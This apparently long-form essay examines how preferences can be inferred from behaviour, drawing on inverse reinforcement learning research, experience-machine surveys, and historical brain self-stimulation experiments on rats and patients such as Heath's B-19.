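To get further, observers need assumptions about what counts as rational or what people could plausibly want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and observed behaviour cannot supply them. An obvious place to look for them is psychologists' knowledge of the mistakes people make.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Evans and colleagues point out that a model could predict such a person's actions well and still fail to identify what they value. Their own model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a kind of impatience in which a person divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd, where a larger k means more impatience.

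Suppose k is 1, and a cigarette gives the smoker 5 units of pleasure at once but does her 8 units of harm a day later. Ten days in advance, the pleasure counts for 5/11, or about 0.45, and the harm for 8/12, or about 0.67, so she sincerely plans not to smoke. When the moment comes, the pleasure counts for 5 and the harm for only 4, so she smokes. One reward function now explains both her stated plan and her smoking.

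Evans and colleagues tested the idea with an imaginary person who walks through a small town to find lunch. On two days out of three she ends up at a doughnut shop. On the other day she reaches a vegetarian café by a long detour that bypasses the doughnut shop. A model that ignores impatience infers that she prefers doughnuts, because she chose them more often. The researchers' model allows for impatience, and it gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, since the detour looks like an attempt to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% also thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so people in general may be evenly divided.

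The model produces an answer because the researchers considered only planners that are rational apart from false beliefs, impatience and noise. Those restrictions are sensible, but an observer who assumes the wrong bias can badly misjudge a person's preferences. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late because she underestimated the work. An observer who attributes this to impatience might conclude that she enjoys writing all night. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that any list of biases depends on current psychology, which may have missed some important ones.

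When observers know what kind of mistake a person makes, the mistake can help them infer her preferences. In an example from Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person would stay away from a dangerous hole whichever of two prizes she preferred, so her caution doesn't show which one she wants. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the prize she wants more, so observers can tell which it is.

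### Learning the bias from data

Researchers could also try to learn how a person plans instead of assuming it. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated agents in small mazes where some squares carried rewards. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted. A neural network had to learn both how the agents planned and what they wanted. The researchers then measured what share of the available reward someone would collect by acting on the network's inferences.

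In one version, the network was told what the agents wanted in 7,000 of the 8,000 mazes. It learned the planner from those and then inferred the rewards in the rest, which led to about 90% of the available reward. In another version, it wasn't told what the agents wanted in any maze, but it started with a planner trained to imitate perfect rationality, which it could then adjust. That led to about 86%. Assuming that the agents were rational apart from random slips led to 80%, and assuming perfect rationality led to 67%.

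Without that rational starting point, the network's conclusions led to only about 3% of the reward. Yet the network was better at predicting what the agents would do. For a perfectly rational agent in new mazes, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the version that started from rationality. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that a planner and a reward function can be wrong in ways that cancel out.

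Both successful versions depended on an assumption. To use the first on the smoker, we would already need to know what she wants elsewhere in her life, such as to pay her rent and catch her train, and would have to assume that she plans the same way about cigarettes. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. The networks also planned less accurately than an exact planner. For a perfectly rational agent, inference with the exact planner led to 98% of the reward, and inference with the networks led to about 87%.

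### Looking inside the agent

Two people may behave identically but reach their decisions differently. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, a poker player who has a full house, kings and tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat her. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can call or fold, and she calls.

She may want to win money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win big. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites. If she wants money, she calls because she works out from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants Bob, she calls because she judges from his confidence that she will probably lose.

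Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head could tell whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when her chances are good or bad. But they would first have to know which parts of the procedure stand for the cards, Bob and winning. A computer program may have labels such as "card estimate", though these could be misleading, and a brain has none. Similarly, someone who found the brain activity that precedes the smoker lighting up would still have to know whether it amounted to wanting a cigarette, expecting to enjoy one or being unable to stop.

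In practice we could watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that we would rely on many normative assumptions to interpret what we saw. Theorem 1 also covers those games, because it applies to her complete policy.

### Treating what people say as more behaviour

The smoker has told her friends that she wants to quit, but this doesn't settle what she prefers, because speaking is also behaviour and her policy already includes it. The greedy pair explains what she says by giving her a reward for saying it. Machine-learning researchers sometimes treat speech this way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that models of noisy but rational choice now cover stated preferences and ordinary utterances as well as actions.

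What she says is evidence of what she wants if we assume that she usually tries to tell the truth and usually knows what she wants. Most people make both assumptions without noticing. The assumptions are reasonable, but we can't confirm them just by listening to her, because a person who talked of quitting only to please her friends might say exactly the same things, including that she was being honest.

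People's judgements of themselves are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people's answers about their own values depended on the order of the questions. In another study, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. If the smoker's view of her own weakness depends on what she has just been asked or told, someone still has to decide which of her statements to believe.

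### The principle of charity

Philosophers of language met a similar problem. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Donald Davidson imagined someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter can find out which sentences the speaker holds true, but can't tell what the speaker means without knowing what he believes, or what he believes without knowing what he means. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true by the interpreter's own standards.

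In his 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation", David Lewis tried to work out the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man called Karl from all the physical facts about him. Lewis's principle of charity said that Karl should believe and want roughly what a person with his history ought to. A separate principle required his beliefs and desires to make sense of his actions.

Charity rules out the absurd explanations of the smoker, such as that she wants to lose her job and her friends and plans everything backwards. It is less help in choosing between wanting to smoke and wanting to quit, because here Lewis's two principles support different answers. If we take her to want to quit, her desire is sensible and her words are true, but she acts against that desire. If we take her to want to smoke, she acts rationally, but we have to treat what she says as a lie or a mistake.

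Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a modern assumption similar to charity, based on what psychologists call resource rationality. They assume that people make good use of limited time, attention and memory, and that many apparent errors are reasonable shortcuts. Habit, for instance, saves people the effort of planning each action afresh. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore give more weight to decisions people make after longer thought. If the smoker lights up without thinking but has thought for months about quitting, her wish to quit would count for more than her lighting up.

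They suggest that this assumption may succeed where simplicity fails. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered similar ideas, but thought the approach would be extremely difficult to carry out and would wrongly treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. The approach also wouldn't help with a smoker who had thought for months and decided to keep smoking.

### What happens if the assumed planner is slightly wrong

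Nobody has a perfect account of how people plan, and a nearly correct one can still get a person's preferences backwards. Suppose the smoker lights up on 60% of the occasions when she craves a cigarette. On the standard model, in which better options are exponentially more likely, she prefers smoking by about 0.4 units. But suppose that craving also pushes her towards smoking, enough to turn an even choice into a 62% chance of smoking. Then she slightly prefers not to smoke. Leaving out this modest push reverses the conclusion only because her preference is weak.

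Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, a model of them can be as close as one likes to the truth in every situation and still lead to a huge error in the inferred reward. To prove this, they constructed a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the observer happened to record. They thought such a case was unlikely in practice.

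More hopefully, they also proved that if behaviour responds smoothly to what people want, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Responding smoothly means, roughly, that wanting a thing more never makes someone less likely to choose it. That holds for most choices between chocolate and vanilla, but perhaps not for a smoker who wants to quit so much that her anxiety about it makes her smoke more.

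Hong and colleagues then tested this on ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model of the players more realistic, the program's estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved. This is encouraging, but everyone knew that the players were aiming for the landing pad, whereas the smoker's goal is in dispute.

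Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, were more pessimistic. They objected that the hopeful result assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false, and that it measures error misleadingly. A reward of 0.01 for quitting and a reward of −0.01 are numerically close, but they make opposite choices optimal. Skalse and Abate instead measured how similarly two reward functions rank policies, whereas their earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had only covered whether two reward functions were equivalent. They found that observers with enough data will recover the correct ranking of policies if the standard model of noisy choice is exactly right, but that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

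The two teams agree that the worst case is very bad but disagree about how often anything like it happens with real people. A game with ten players can't settle that disagreement.

Observers can be wrong about a person's options as well as about the planner. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, consider a shopper who can't judge the cheaper of two packages on its merits. A robot that doesn't realise this will conclude that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases, such a mistake leads the observer to infer the opposite of what the person wants.

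More recent work has extended the problem to people's beliefs about the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how far behaviour leaves open an agent's beliefs about how its environment works, and therefore what the agent might do in new circumstances. For example, the smoker may believe that her brand is harmless, and would stop if she learned that it wasn't. A 2026 review, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reports, however, that if an observer sees someone act in environments that work differently enough, the inferred rewards can carry over to a new environment even though the observer hasn't identified them completely. Results like this are useful once we have the right planner, but they don't identify it.

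### Why people still agree about what others want

People infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Hardly anyone who met the smoker would think she was trying to lose her friends. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation and that go beyond a preference for simplicity. They consider these assumptions rich and partly arbitrary, so they expect the correct account of a person to be complex.

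A rival account needs fewer assumptions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a 2009 proposal by Chris Baker and colleagues that people understand one another by "inverse planning". They reason backwards from actions to goals, using a rough idea of how a rational agent would pursue a goal. If we add the limits on time and attention that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues emphasise, one general assumption could largely explain why people agree, namely that others pursue their goals about as well as they can. People would learn about particular weaknesses from experience.

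Both accounts need an assumption that behaviour doesn't supply, so neither conflicts with Theorem 1, but they differ over how much that assumption has to contain. The lunch experiments give some support to inverse planning. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain single walks in their own words, most of the explanations involved preferences, false beliefs or temptation, and the model picked out the same three leading explanations for each walk. But people agreed much less about what the walker preferred when she had chosen doughnuts twice and the café once. We might expect more agreement if everyone relied on the same simple assumption, although the evidence may just have been weak.

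Agreement also doesn't show that people are right, since they could all share the same mistaken assumption, and it may fail in unusual cases. In a comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a reader imagined a machine that concludes people want heroin because, after trying it, they would be happy and act as if they wanted more. The machine therefore treats their present avoidance of heroin as a mistake.

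An observer could likewise say that the woman with the implant always wanted pleasure above all and refused because she planned badly. Her behaviour would fit equally well with the claim that she always wanted her old life, and that the current now disrupts her planning as craving disrupts the smoker's.

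## What people refuse in advance, and how far the refusal can be trusted

The woman's reasons for refusing the implant might help show whether she valued her old life or merely planned badly. Philosophers have mostly studied such reasons through the experience machine from Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Since about 2010, some have also surveyed people to find out how many refuse it and why.

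### Nozick's machine

Nozick imagined neuropsychologists who can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You choose the experiences beforehand. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, people plug in for two years in Nozick's 1974 version and for life in his 1989 version. In the later version they also forget having entered, so that knowing about the machine can't spoil their pleasures. Nozick asked readers to assume that nobody outside needs them, since everyone else can plug in too, and he still expected most people to refuse.

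One could argue from this that most people value reality, so reality is valuable. The conclusion doesn't follow, because most people also value wealth and there is nothing wrong with someone who doesn't. A better version of the argument looks for the best explanation of the refusals. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set it out in roughly these steps:

1. Life in the machine would feel much better than life outside it.
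2. The vast majority of reasonable people say they prefer reality, even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others.
3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of *that* is that reality is good for people in itself.

Therefore it is reasonable to reject hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it.

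We need only the first three steps to find out what people value. A hedonist about well-being could accept those steps and hold that people care about something that does them no good.

Most of the survey researchers wanted to test hedonism about well-being, so they treat as distortions some answers that are good evidence of what people value. For example, one philosopher in a survey refused the machine, saying "I cannot ignore my husband and son". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a failure to follow the instructions, since Nozick had told readers to set such duties aside. But anyone who gives this answer has said what they value. The woman refused the implant for a similar reason, and nobody had told her to leave her daughter out of the decision.

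### Simulated lives and bare pleasure

A person in the experience machine has a varied life that isn't real but believes it is. The implant gives the woman only pleasure, but she still lives in the real world and knows what the surgeon did to her.

Someone who refuses the implant may only want other experiences, such as excitement or the feeling of being loved, and might happily enter the experience machine. One commenter on Muehlhauser's *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* thought that a pleasure machine could work as promised only if it were "a Matrix-quality reality engine", and would have accepted that. Refusing the experience machine is better evidence that people care about more than their own experiences, because the machine offers them any experience they could ask for.

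But people may refuse the machine because they don't want to be deceived or to live among simulated friends, and neither objection applies to the implant. To find out whether people object to wireheading, we need to ask them about something more like it.

In *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, Inglis (2021) described a machine that gives its users a constant high like heroin's, with no simulated world, and asked people to imagine every sentient being connected to one. Only 5.3% of her respondents, at a Chinese university, agreed that this was a good future that we should want to achieve. But because she asked about everyone's future, people may have answered on moral grounds, and some who rejected the machine for everyone might still want to use it themselves.

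Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared the experience machine with an "experience pill", which makes people feel better without changing what they perceive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 29% of their subjects accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill. The implant also leaves perception unchanged, but it is meant to give constant pleasure, as Inglis's machine is. So the two surveys closest to wireheading found 5% and 53% in favour.

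The pill may have been more acceptable than the machine because people find pills less alarming, or because they mind losing touch with the world more than they mind artificial pleasure. If the second explanation is right, some people who refuse the machine would accept an implant that let them go on seeing their families.

### The reasons people give

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality.

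He also asked them to justify their answers. About a third of those who refused had rejected part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down or wouldn't deliver the bliss. He thought another 10% had been swayed by overactive imaginations and found the machine scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unfair to dismiss people for calling the machine unnatural, since its artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

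Even if we leave out both groups, about 37 students refused and 13 accepted, so nearly three in four still preferred reality. Fear of malfunction therefore explains only some of the refusals, if people gave their real reasons. Weijers warns that they may not have, because people often have a gut reaction first and think of a justification afterwards.

Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much. Guido Löhr found similar failures of imagination in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the non-philosophers who did.

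### People who learn that they are already in the machine

If people refuse the machine because they care about reality, it shouldn't matter whether they start inside or outside it. In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested testing this by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in.

Felipe De Brigard ran this test and published the results in 2010. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes his scenario, a man in a black jacket and sunglasses comes to your door one Saturday morning. He apologises and explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, then asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard gave different versions to groups of 24 students:

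- In one version, your real life is in a maximum-security prison. Only three of the 24 students chose reality.
- In another, you are really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Half the students chose to stay in the machine.
- A further version says only that your life outside is not at all like the life you have experienced so far. Here 59% stayed.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the first result, that 13% chose reality, as if reversing Nozick's question had caused it, and doesn't mention the prison. But a person could value reality highly and still not want to go to prison for it.

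The Monaco result is more surprising, because half the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious. This suggests they were attached to the life they knew. De Brigard concluded that Nozick's readers are attached to their own lives in the same way, and that this could explain why they refuse the machine. But he didn't ask any of his students Nozick's original question, so we can only compare his results with those of other groups.

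The remaining version also gives Nozick some support. About 41% of the students were willing to give up the only life they had known for an unfamiliar one, when the only advantage mentioned was that the new life was real. Attachment to the familiar can't explain their choice, because it would have kept them in the machine. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that De Brigard's cases make familiarity favour the machine rather than removing its influence.

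De Brigard (2025) remains unpersuaded, arguing in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that attachment to the status quo and aversion to risk may both influence people's answers. He adds that users of virtual environments such as Second Life find meaning and fulfilment there. But Second Life users meet real people, so their example doesn't show whether simulated friends would be enough.

### Bias, or attachment to particular people

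Status quo bias is an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes an experiment in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. Only about 10% accepted an offer to swap for free, though random assignment should have left about half with the gift they liked less. In general, people give about twice as much weight to losing something they have as to gaining something equivalent.

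Weijers thinks the same thing happens with the machine. In his own reversed story, you are at a conference on the experience machine when someone tells you that you are in one. You take a pill to visit reality, which is a little duller. Most of your friends don't exist there, and your supposed father isn't the person you know as Dad. Far more people chose the machine when Weijers presented this story than when he presented Nozick's.

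But the story also gives people a good reason to go back. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that people in reversed cases are trying to keep specific things they value, such as their relationships and the places they know. In his survey of a more varied group of people in two countries, 71% chose to stay in the machine when leaving meant starting life anew. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, describes Smith's view and accepts that the surveys may reflect a rational preference for familiar people and places.

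The two cases seem different. A student who keeps a mug has owned it for a few minutes and would presumably have kept the chocolate just as readily if given that instead. A mother who wouldn't exchange her daughter for an equally charming girl isn't making the same kind of mistake. She would also have loved a different daughter, but that gives her no reason to agree to a swap now.

In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) tested how much relationships matter. He offered 140 people in the United States a permanent place in a machine that would give them vastly more enjoyable experiences, including time with improved versions of their favourite people. Asked what would be best for themselves, 42% said they should accept. He told another 101 people that their families and friends had all gone into machines of their own and could no longer be reached, and 68% of this group said they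 should accept.

Weijers concluded that reality matters less than other people do, which may be right. But both groups could have had simulated company, so if people wanted only the *experience* of being with their families, it shouldn't have mattered so much whether their real families were still outside. A natural explanation is that many of them wanted their actual families and settled for the simulation when they couldn't have them. On this reading they care about reality, but mostly about the real people in it. Even with no family or friends left to stay for, 32% still refused.

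### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers had also tried to design a case in which neither option was the status quo. A stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in an experience machine, where he has had nearly all his best experiences. He must now choose reality or the machine for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked which choice would be best for Boris himself. About 55% of the students chose the machine, compared with 16% in Nozick's original case.

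The large difference between the two results suggests that answers to the original question overstate how much people prefer reality. It's less clear that status quo bias is responsible. In the published study, students answered almost the same way when Boris had not already spent half his life in a machine, and the small difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.457). An earlier run found a bigger gap, with 60% choosing the machine when he had spent half his life in one and 48% when he had not. Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself had a clearer effect.

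Weijers also changed the question from what people would choose, which Nozick had asked, to what would be best for Boris himself. Someone could think the machine would be best for her and still refuse it, just as she might take a worse job to be near a sick parent. So the Boris case is a better test of what people think makes a life go well than of what they value.

Rowland offers another reason why the 55% who chose the machine need not be hedonists. They may think that reality and pleasure both matter, but that this much extra pleasure is worth more than reality. Someone whose real life was nothing but pain and loneliness could reasonably enter the machine and still regret what she gave up.

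Rowland therefore gave 81 people a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way. Seventy-three (90%) said he should choose the real life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises the study for not letting them answer that the two lives were equally good. That is a fair criticism of the design, but Rowland also asked for explanations. Only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference, and most wrote that reality matters in itself.

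Weijers and Nicholls raise a more serious objection, the "freebie problem". Suppose you are 99% sure that only pleasure matters. If two lives are equally pleasant and one is real, you should choose the real one, because you lose no pleasure and there is a 1% chance that it's better. Rowland's result therefore shows that people think reality might matter, but not that they would give anything up for it. To find that out, researchers have to offer a choice in which the real life is less pleasant, as Nozick did.

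About 45% still chose reality for Boris when he was the one who would have to give up a vastly more enjoyable life in the machine. Taken together, the surveys suggest that many people want both pleasure and reality, and that what they would have to give up affects which they choose. In Weijers's 2018 survey, people who had recently felt depressed were more likely to accept the machine, which weakly supports this. That result may be a coincidence, though, because he checked many possible factors without correcting for their number.

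### The debunking argument

Hedonists can use these results to argue that advance refusals tell us nothing about what people value. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whether people refuse artificial happiness depends on things that should be irrelevant, such as whether they already have it.
2. The best explanation is that they refuse because of bias, or because they fail to imagine the state as described.
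3. A refusal that comes from bias or a failure of imagination is no evidence of what a person values.

Therefore people's refusals are no evidence that they value anything besides pleasure.

The surveys support the first premise fairly well, although one of the factors it treats as irrelevant, whether a person would lose her family, does bear on what she values. The second premise is true of some refusals, but it does not explain well why some students chose to leave De Brigard's machine for an unknown reality, or why some people chose a less enjoyable real life for Boris.

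The third premise is too strong. Suppose that people who value reality would refuse the machine 90% of the time, and that people who care only about pleasure would refuse it 60% of the time, out of bias. If you start out thinking a person is equally likely to be either kind, her refusal is weak evidence that she values reality, and should raise your estimate of that from 50% to 60%. A refusal would be no evidence only if pure pleasure-seekers refused just as often as everyone else. The surveys can't show whether they do, because nobody knows in advance which respondents are pure pleasure-seekers.

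A somewhat different problem is that people may fail to imagine permanent bliss, because nobody who answers these questions has felt it. Weijers explains that our intuitions about an unfamiliar case draw on the nearest thing we have experienced and include details the story has ruled out. A person who hears "machine" may think of machines that break. A commenter on *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* suspected that people picture something like a morphine pump.

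People sometimes misjudge how they will feel, for instance after a misfortune. But if a person underestimates how pleasant the implant would be, her refusal is mistaken only if a correct estimate would have changed her answer. A woman who refuses because she has a daughter to bring up would still have that reason if she knew how pleasant the implant would be.

Some hedonists argue that people refuse the machine because they want pleasure. Matthew Silverstein claimed in 2000 that pleasure shapes all our desires, including our desire for reality. A weaker version is plausible. The thought of being plugged in for life is distressing, and people may refuse to avoid that distress, much as some people avoid the dentist even though they would be better off going. The desire for pleasure is less convincing as a complete explanation. Most people choose the option they have just been told is less pleasant,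 and Silverstein has to say that an unconscious desire for pleasure makes them do it. A desire for reality that began as a way of getting pleasure could also still be a desire for reality, just as a man who first visits his neighbour for her cooking may later come to care about her.

If status quo bias is a reason to dismiss the woman's refusal before the operation, it is also a reason to distrust what she says afterwards. A month after the operation, the implant is her status quo, and she resists having it removed. De Brigard's results suggest that people would resist leaving a state simply because they were used to it.

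Smith doubted that surveys could settle this, because someone ticking a box doesn't have the feelings of someone who really faces the choice. *Affect, Rationality, and the Experience Machine* allows that researchers can test thought experiments that people can understand without much feeling. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people may judge more rationally when they are calm. That is a good reply if we want to know what is valuable, but less good if we want to know what someone would do when actually offered the surgery.

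### Do people act for pleasure alone?

If people pursued only pleasure, they could refuse the implant only by mistake or because they didn't believe the offer. Muehlhauser argued that people don't pursue only pleasure, following up an earlier post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, which took the same view. A commenter summarised the argument they were both attacking: people ultimately desire only pleasure, and a benevolent machine should maximise whatever people ultimately desire, so it should maximise pleasure. The commenter agreed that this was a bad argument but asked who was making it.

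Muehlhauser also cited research showing that wanting and liking are separate but overlapping processes in the brain. Dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, drives wanting but isn't necessary for liking. Mice with raised dopamine work harder for sweet food but show no more sign of enjoying it. People with Parkinson's disease have lost many of their dopamine neurons, but they find chocolate milk as pleasant as ever.

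Rats normally react to very salty water with disgust, but they like it if their bodies are short of salt. In the most interesting experiment, researchers gave intense doses of salt to rats that had never been short of it before. They observed brain activity associated with wanting, so the rats seemed to want something they had never enjoyed.

This is good evidence against the theory that animals pursue only what has given them pleasure in the past, but weaker evidence about what people value. Wanting in this sense is a pull towards a reward, and a smoker trying to quit may feel that pull towards cigarettes without valuing them at all. One critic of *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* pointed out that a better machine could stimulate wanting as well as liking. The critic thought that people who claim to want travel and companionship might really want a dopamine hit. If so, the neuroscience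 would show only that the machine has to stimulate more than one part of the brain.

Muehlhauser's evidence therefore can't replace what people say about their reasons, but it does remove one ground for disbelieving them, the assumption that nobody *could* want anything except pleasure.

### Drug use as evidence

Other critics ignore what people say and look at what they do. Many people take heroin, and many more spend whole weekends on computer games. These critics say such people have revealed a preference for a crude kind of wireheading, and that more people will choose it as the technology improves. One commenter on *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* considered people's statements about what they would do almost worthless, and predicted that the streets would be deserted if experience machines were real and easy to get.

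They have a point, because people give up as little when they answer a survey as when they answer Landsburg's pollster. A student who says she would turn down a lifetime of bliss has never had to do it, and she might give in as the smoker does.

Most people don't take heroin, and some give up their lives for others, so behaviour doesn't reveal a general preference for pleasure. Critics can fairly answer that many people avoid heroin only because it is illegal, expensive and dangerous, so low rates of heroin use are weak evidence against wireheading. But we also can't assume that everyone who avoids heroin now would accept a safe substitute.

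The commenter who predicted deserted streets also expected to feel guilty about being drawn into the machine, and said willpower couldn't overcome the attraction. Someone who enters the machine feeling this way has chosen it, but may still value the life outside. Similarly, one person may take heroin because he thinks the pleasure outweighs the harm, while another takes it every day and wishes he could stop.

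## What happened when people's brains were stimulated

People who answer surveys about pleasure machines are guessing about a state they have never been in. A few patients have come closer to it. Since the 1950s, doctors have put electrodes into the brains of people with depression, epilepsy, chronic pain and other illnesses, and some of them controlled the current themselves. None of these patients is known to have spent years in constant pleasure, but what they did and said is evidence about the first two premises of the argument from satisfaction: that a wireheaded person would report being satisfied and want to continue, and that her report would be sincere and accurate.

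### Olds and Milner's rats

In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner were working at McGill University in Montreal. Milner and a fellow student thought that stimulating the reticular formation, a network in the brainstem that controls arousal, might reward an animal. Shizgal recounts in *Brain Stimulation Reward* that the rats they tested instead tended to avoid the parts of a maze where they had received the current.

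One of James Olds's electrodes missed its target and landed in the basal forebrain, towards the front of the brain. Olds put this rat in an open field and pressed a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), Olds noticed that the rat kept going back to wherever it had last received a burst. When the experimenters changed the rewarded place, the rat changed where it searched. Olds then trained it to press a lever that delivered the current. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) announced the discovery, and thousands of experiments followed.

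Some rats pressed a lever for brain stimulation more than 1,000 times an hour. One averaged more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours without a break. Rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, or ran uphill over hurdles. When food was available only in the chamber with the lever, and the current was strong, rats pressed the lever instead of eating and starved. The effect depended on where the electrode was. In one early experiment with 76 electrodes at more or less random points, rats worked for current at 36 of the points and avoided it at 11.

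The starving rats chose the current over food, but their choice doesn't show that they enjoyed it. Olds called the sites "pleasure centers" in 1956, and people who watch a rat at the lever usually guess that the current makes it feel good. Shizgal accepts that animals tend to repeat what gives them pleasure, but doubts that pleasure is the only reason they repeat an action. Much of what controls an animal's actions probably never reaches awareness. In his last publication, in 1977, Olds himself left open whether all these sites had anything like pleasure in common.

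The rats' persistence may also be weaker evidence of intense pleasure than it seems. Food becomes less rewarding as a rat's stomach fills, but electrical current doesn't make the rat full. A rat might therefore press all night because the reward never wears off, even if no single burst is especially pleasant.

### Robert Heath's patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began putting electrodes into the brains of institutionalised patients in the 1950s. Some who had been almost catatonic with despair smiled, talked and even giggled when he switched on the current, but their symptoms came back when he switched it off. The neuroscientists Morten Kringelbach and Kent Berridge explain in Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* that Heath wanted to make the relief last, so he gave a handful of patients buttons to press whenever they liked.

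One patient, a man with narcolepsy, carried a small stimulator with buttons for several points in his brain, and it counted his presses over seventeen weeks. He most often pressed the button for a point in the septal region, at the base of the forebrain. José Delgado's book *Physical Control of the Mind* records that this button made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but that he could not reach it. His pressing could have been a sign of pleasure or frustration, and perhaps of both.

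Heath was the first researcher to give people buttons for stimulating their own brains. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), he reported on two patients and concluded that people will stimulate parts of their brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. He therefore warned against inferring enjoyment from the number of presses.

Heath's best-known patient was a 24-year-old man he called B-19, who had often been in hospital with suicidal depression and turned out to have epilepsy. B-19 was gay, and Heath set out to change that. Heath let him stimulate different parts of his own brain for limited periods by pressing a button. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's counts of 1,200, 1,500 and 900 presses for the septal region on three occasions. The 1,500 presses took place over three hours, or about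 one every seven seconds. B-19 protested each time Heath's team took the button away, and pleaded for a few more presses.

According to Heath, B-19 reported "feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth", along with sexual arousal and a compulsion to masturbate. Moan and Heath (1972) wrote in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* that he reported and visibly showed pleasure, euphoria, relaxation and confidence. BLTC's web page about the experiments, *Dr Robert Heath*, quotes a stronger description, that B-19 felt "an almost overwhelming euphoria and elation".

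All these descriptions come from his doctors, and none quotes B-19 on what the current felt like. There are reasons to be careful with what the doctors wrote. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, and someone in that position may tell a psychiatrist what he thinks the psychiatrist hopes to hear. Heath also needed the stimulation to be pleasant, because he planned to use the good feelings to start B-19 off on sexual behaviour with women.

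Later accounts disagree about what B-19 conveyed. In BBC's *The science of addiction*, the philosopher David Edmonds wrote that Heath expected words like "fantastic" and did not get them, and wondered whether his patient was just bad at describing feelings. That is hard to reconcile with the euphoria described in Moan and Heath's paper. Their paper is closer to the events, but they had more at stake in what B-19 reported.

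The number of presses is probably the most reliable part of the record, since counting them required no interpretation. The protests are also believable, because Heath had no obvious reason to invent them. So B-19 very likely wanted the current to continue, but it is much less certain that he enjoyed it as much as his doctors claimed.

### A woman with a stimulator at home

B-19 had the button for only a few hours at a time. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) described a 48-year-old woman who could use hers all day. To relieve her severe chronic pain, doctors had placed an electrode in her right thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that passes on sensations from the body. She could adjust the current herself, and it also gave her erotic sensations. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank,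 reports that she felt these most when she turned the device almost to full power and kept pressing.

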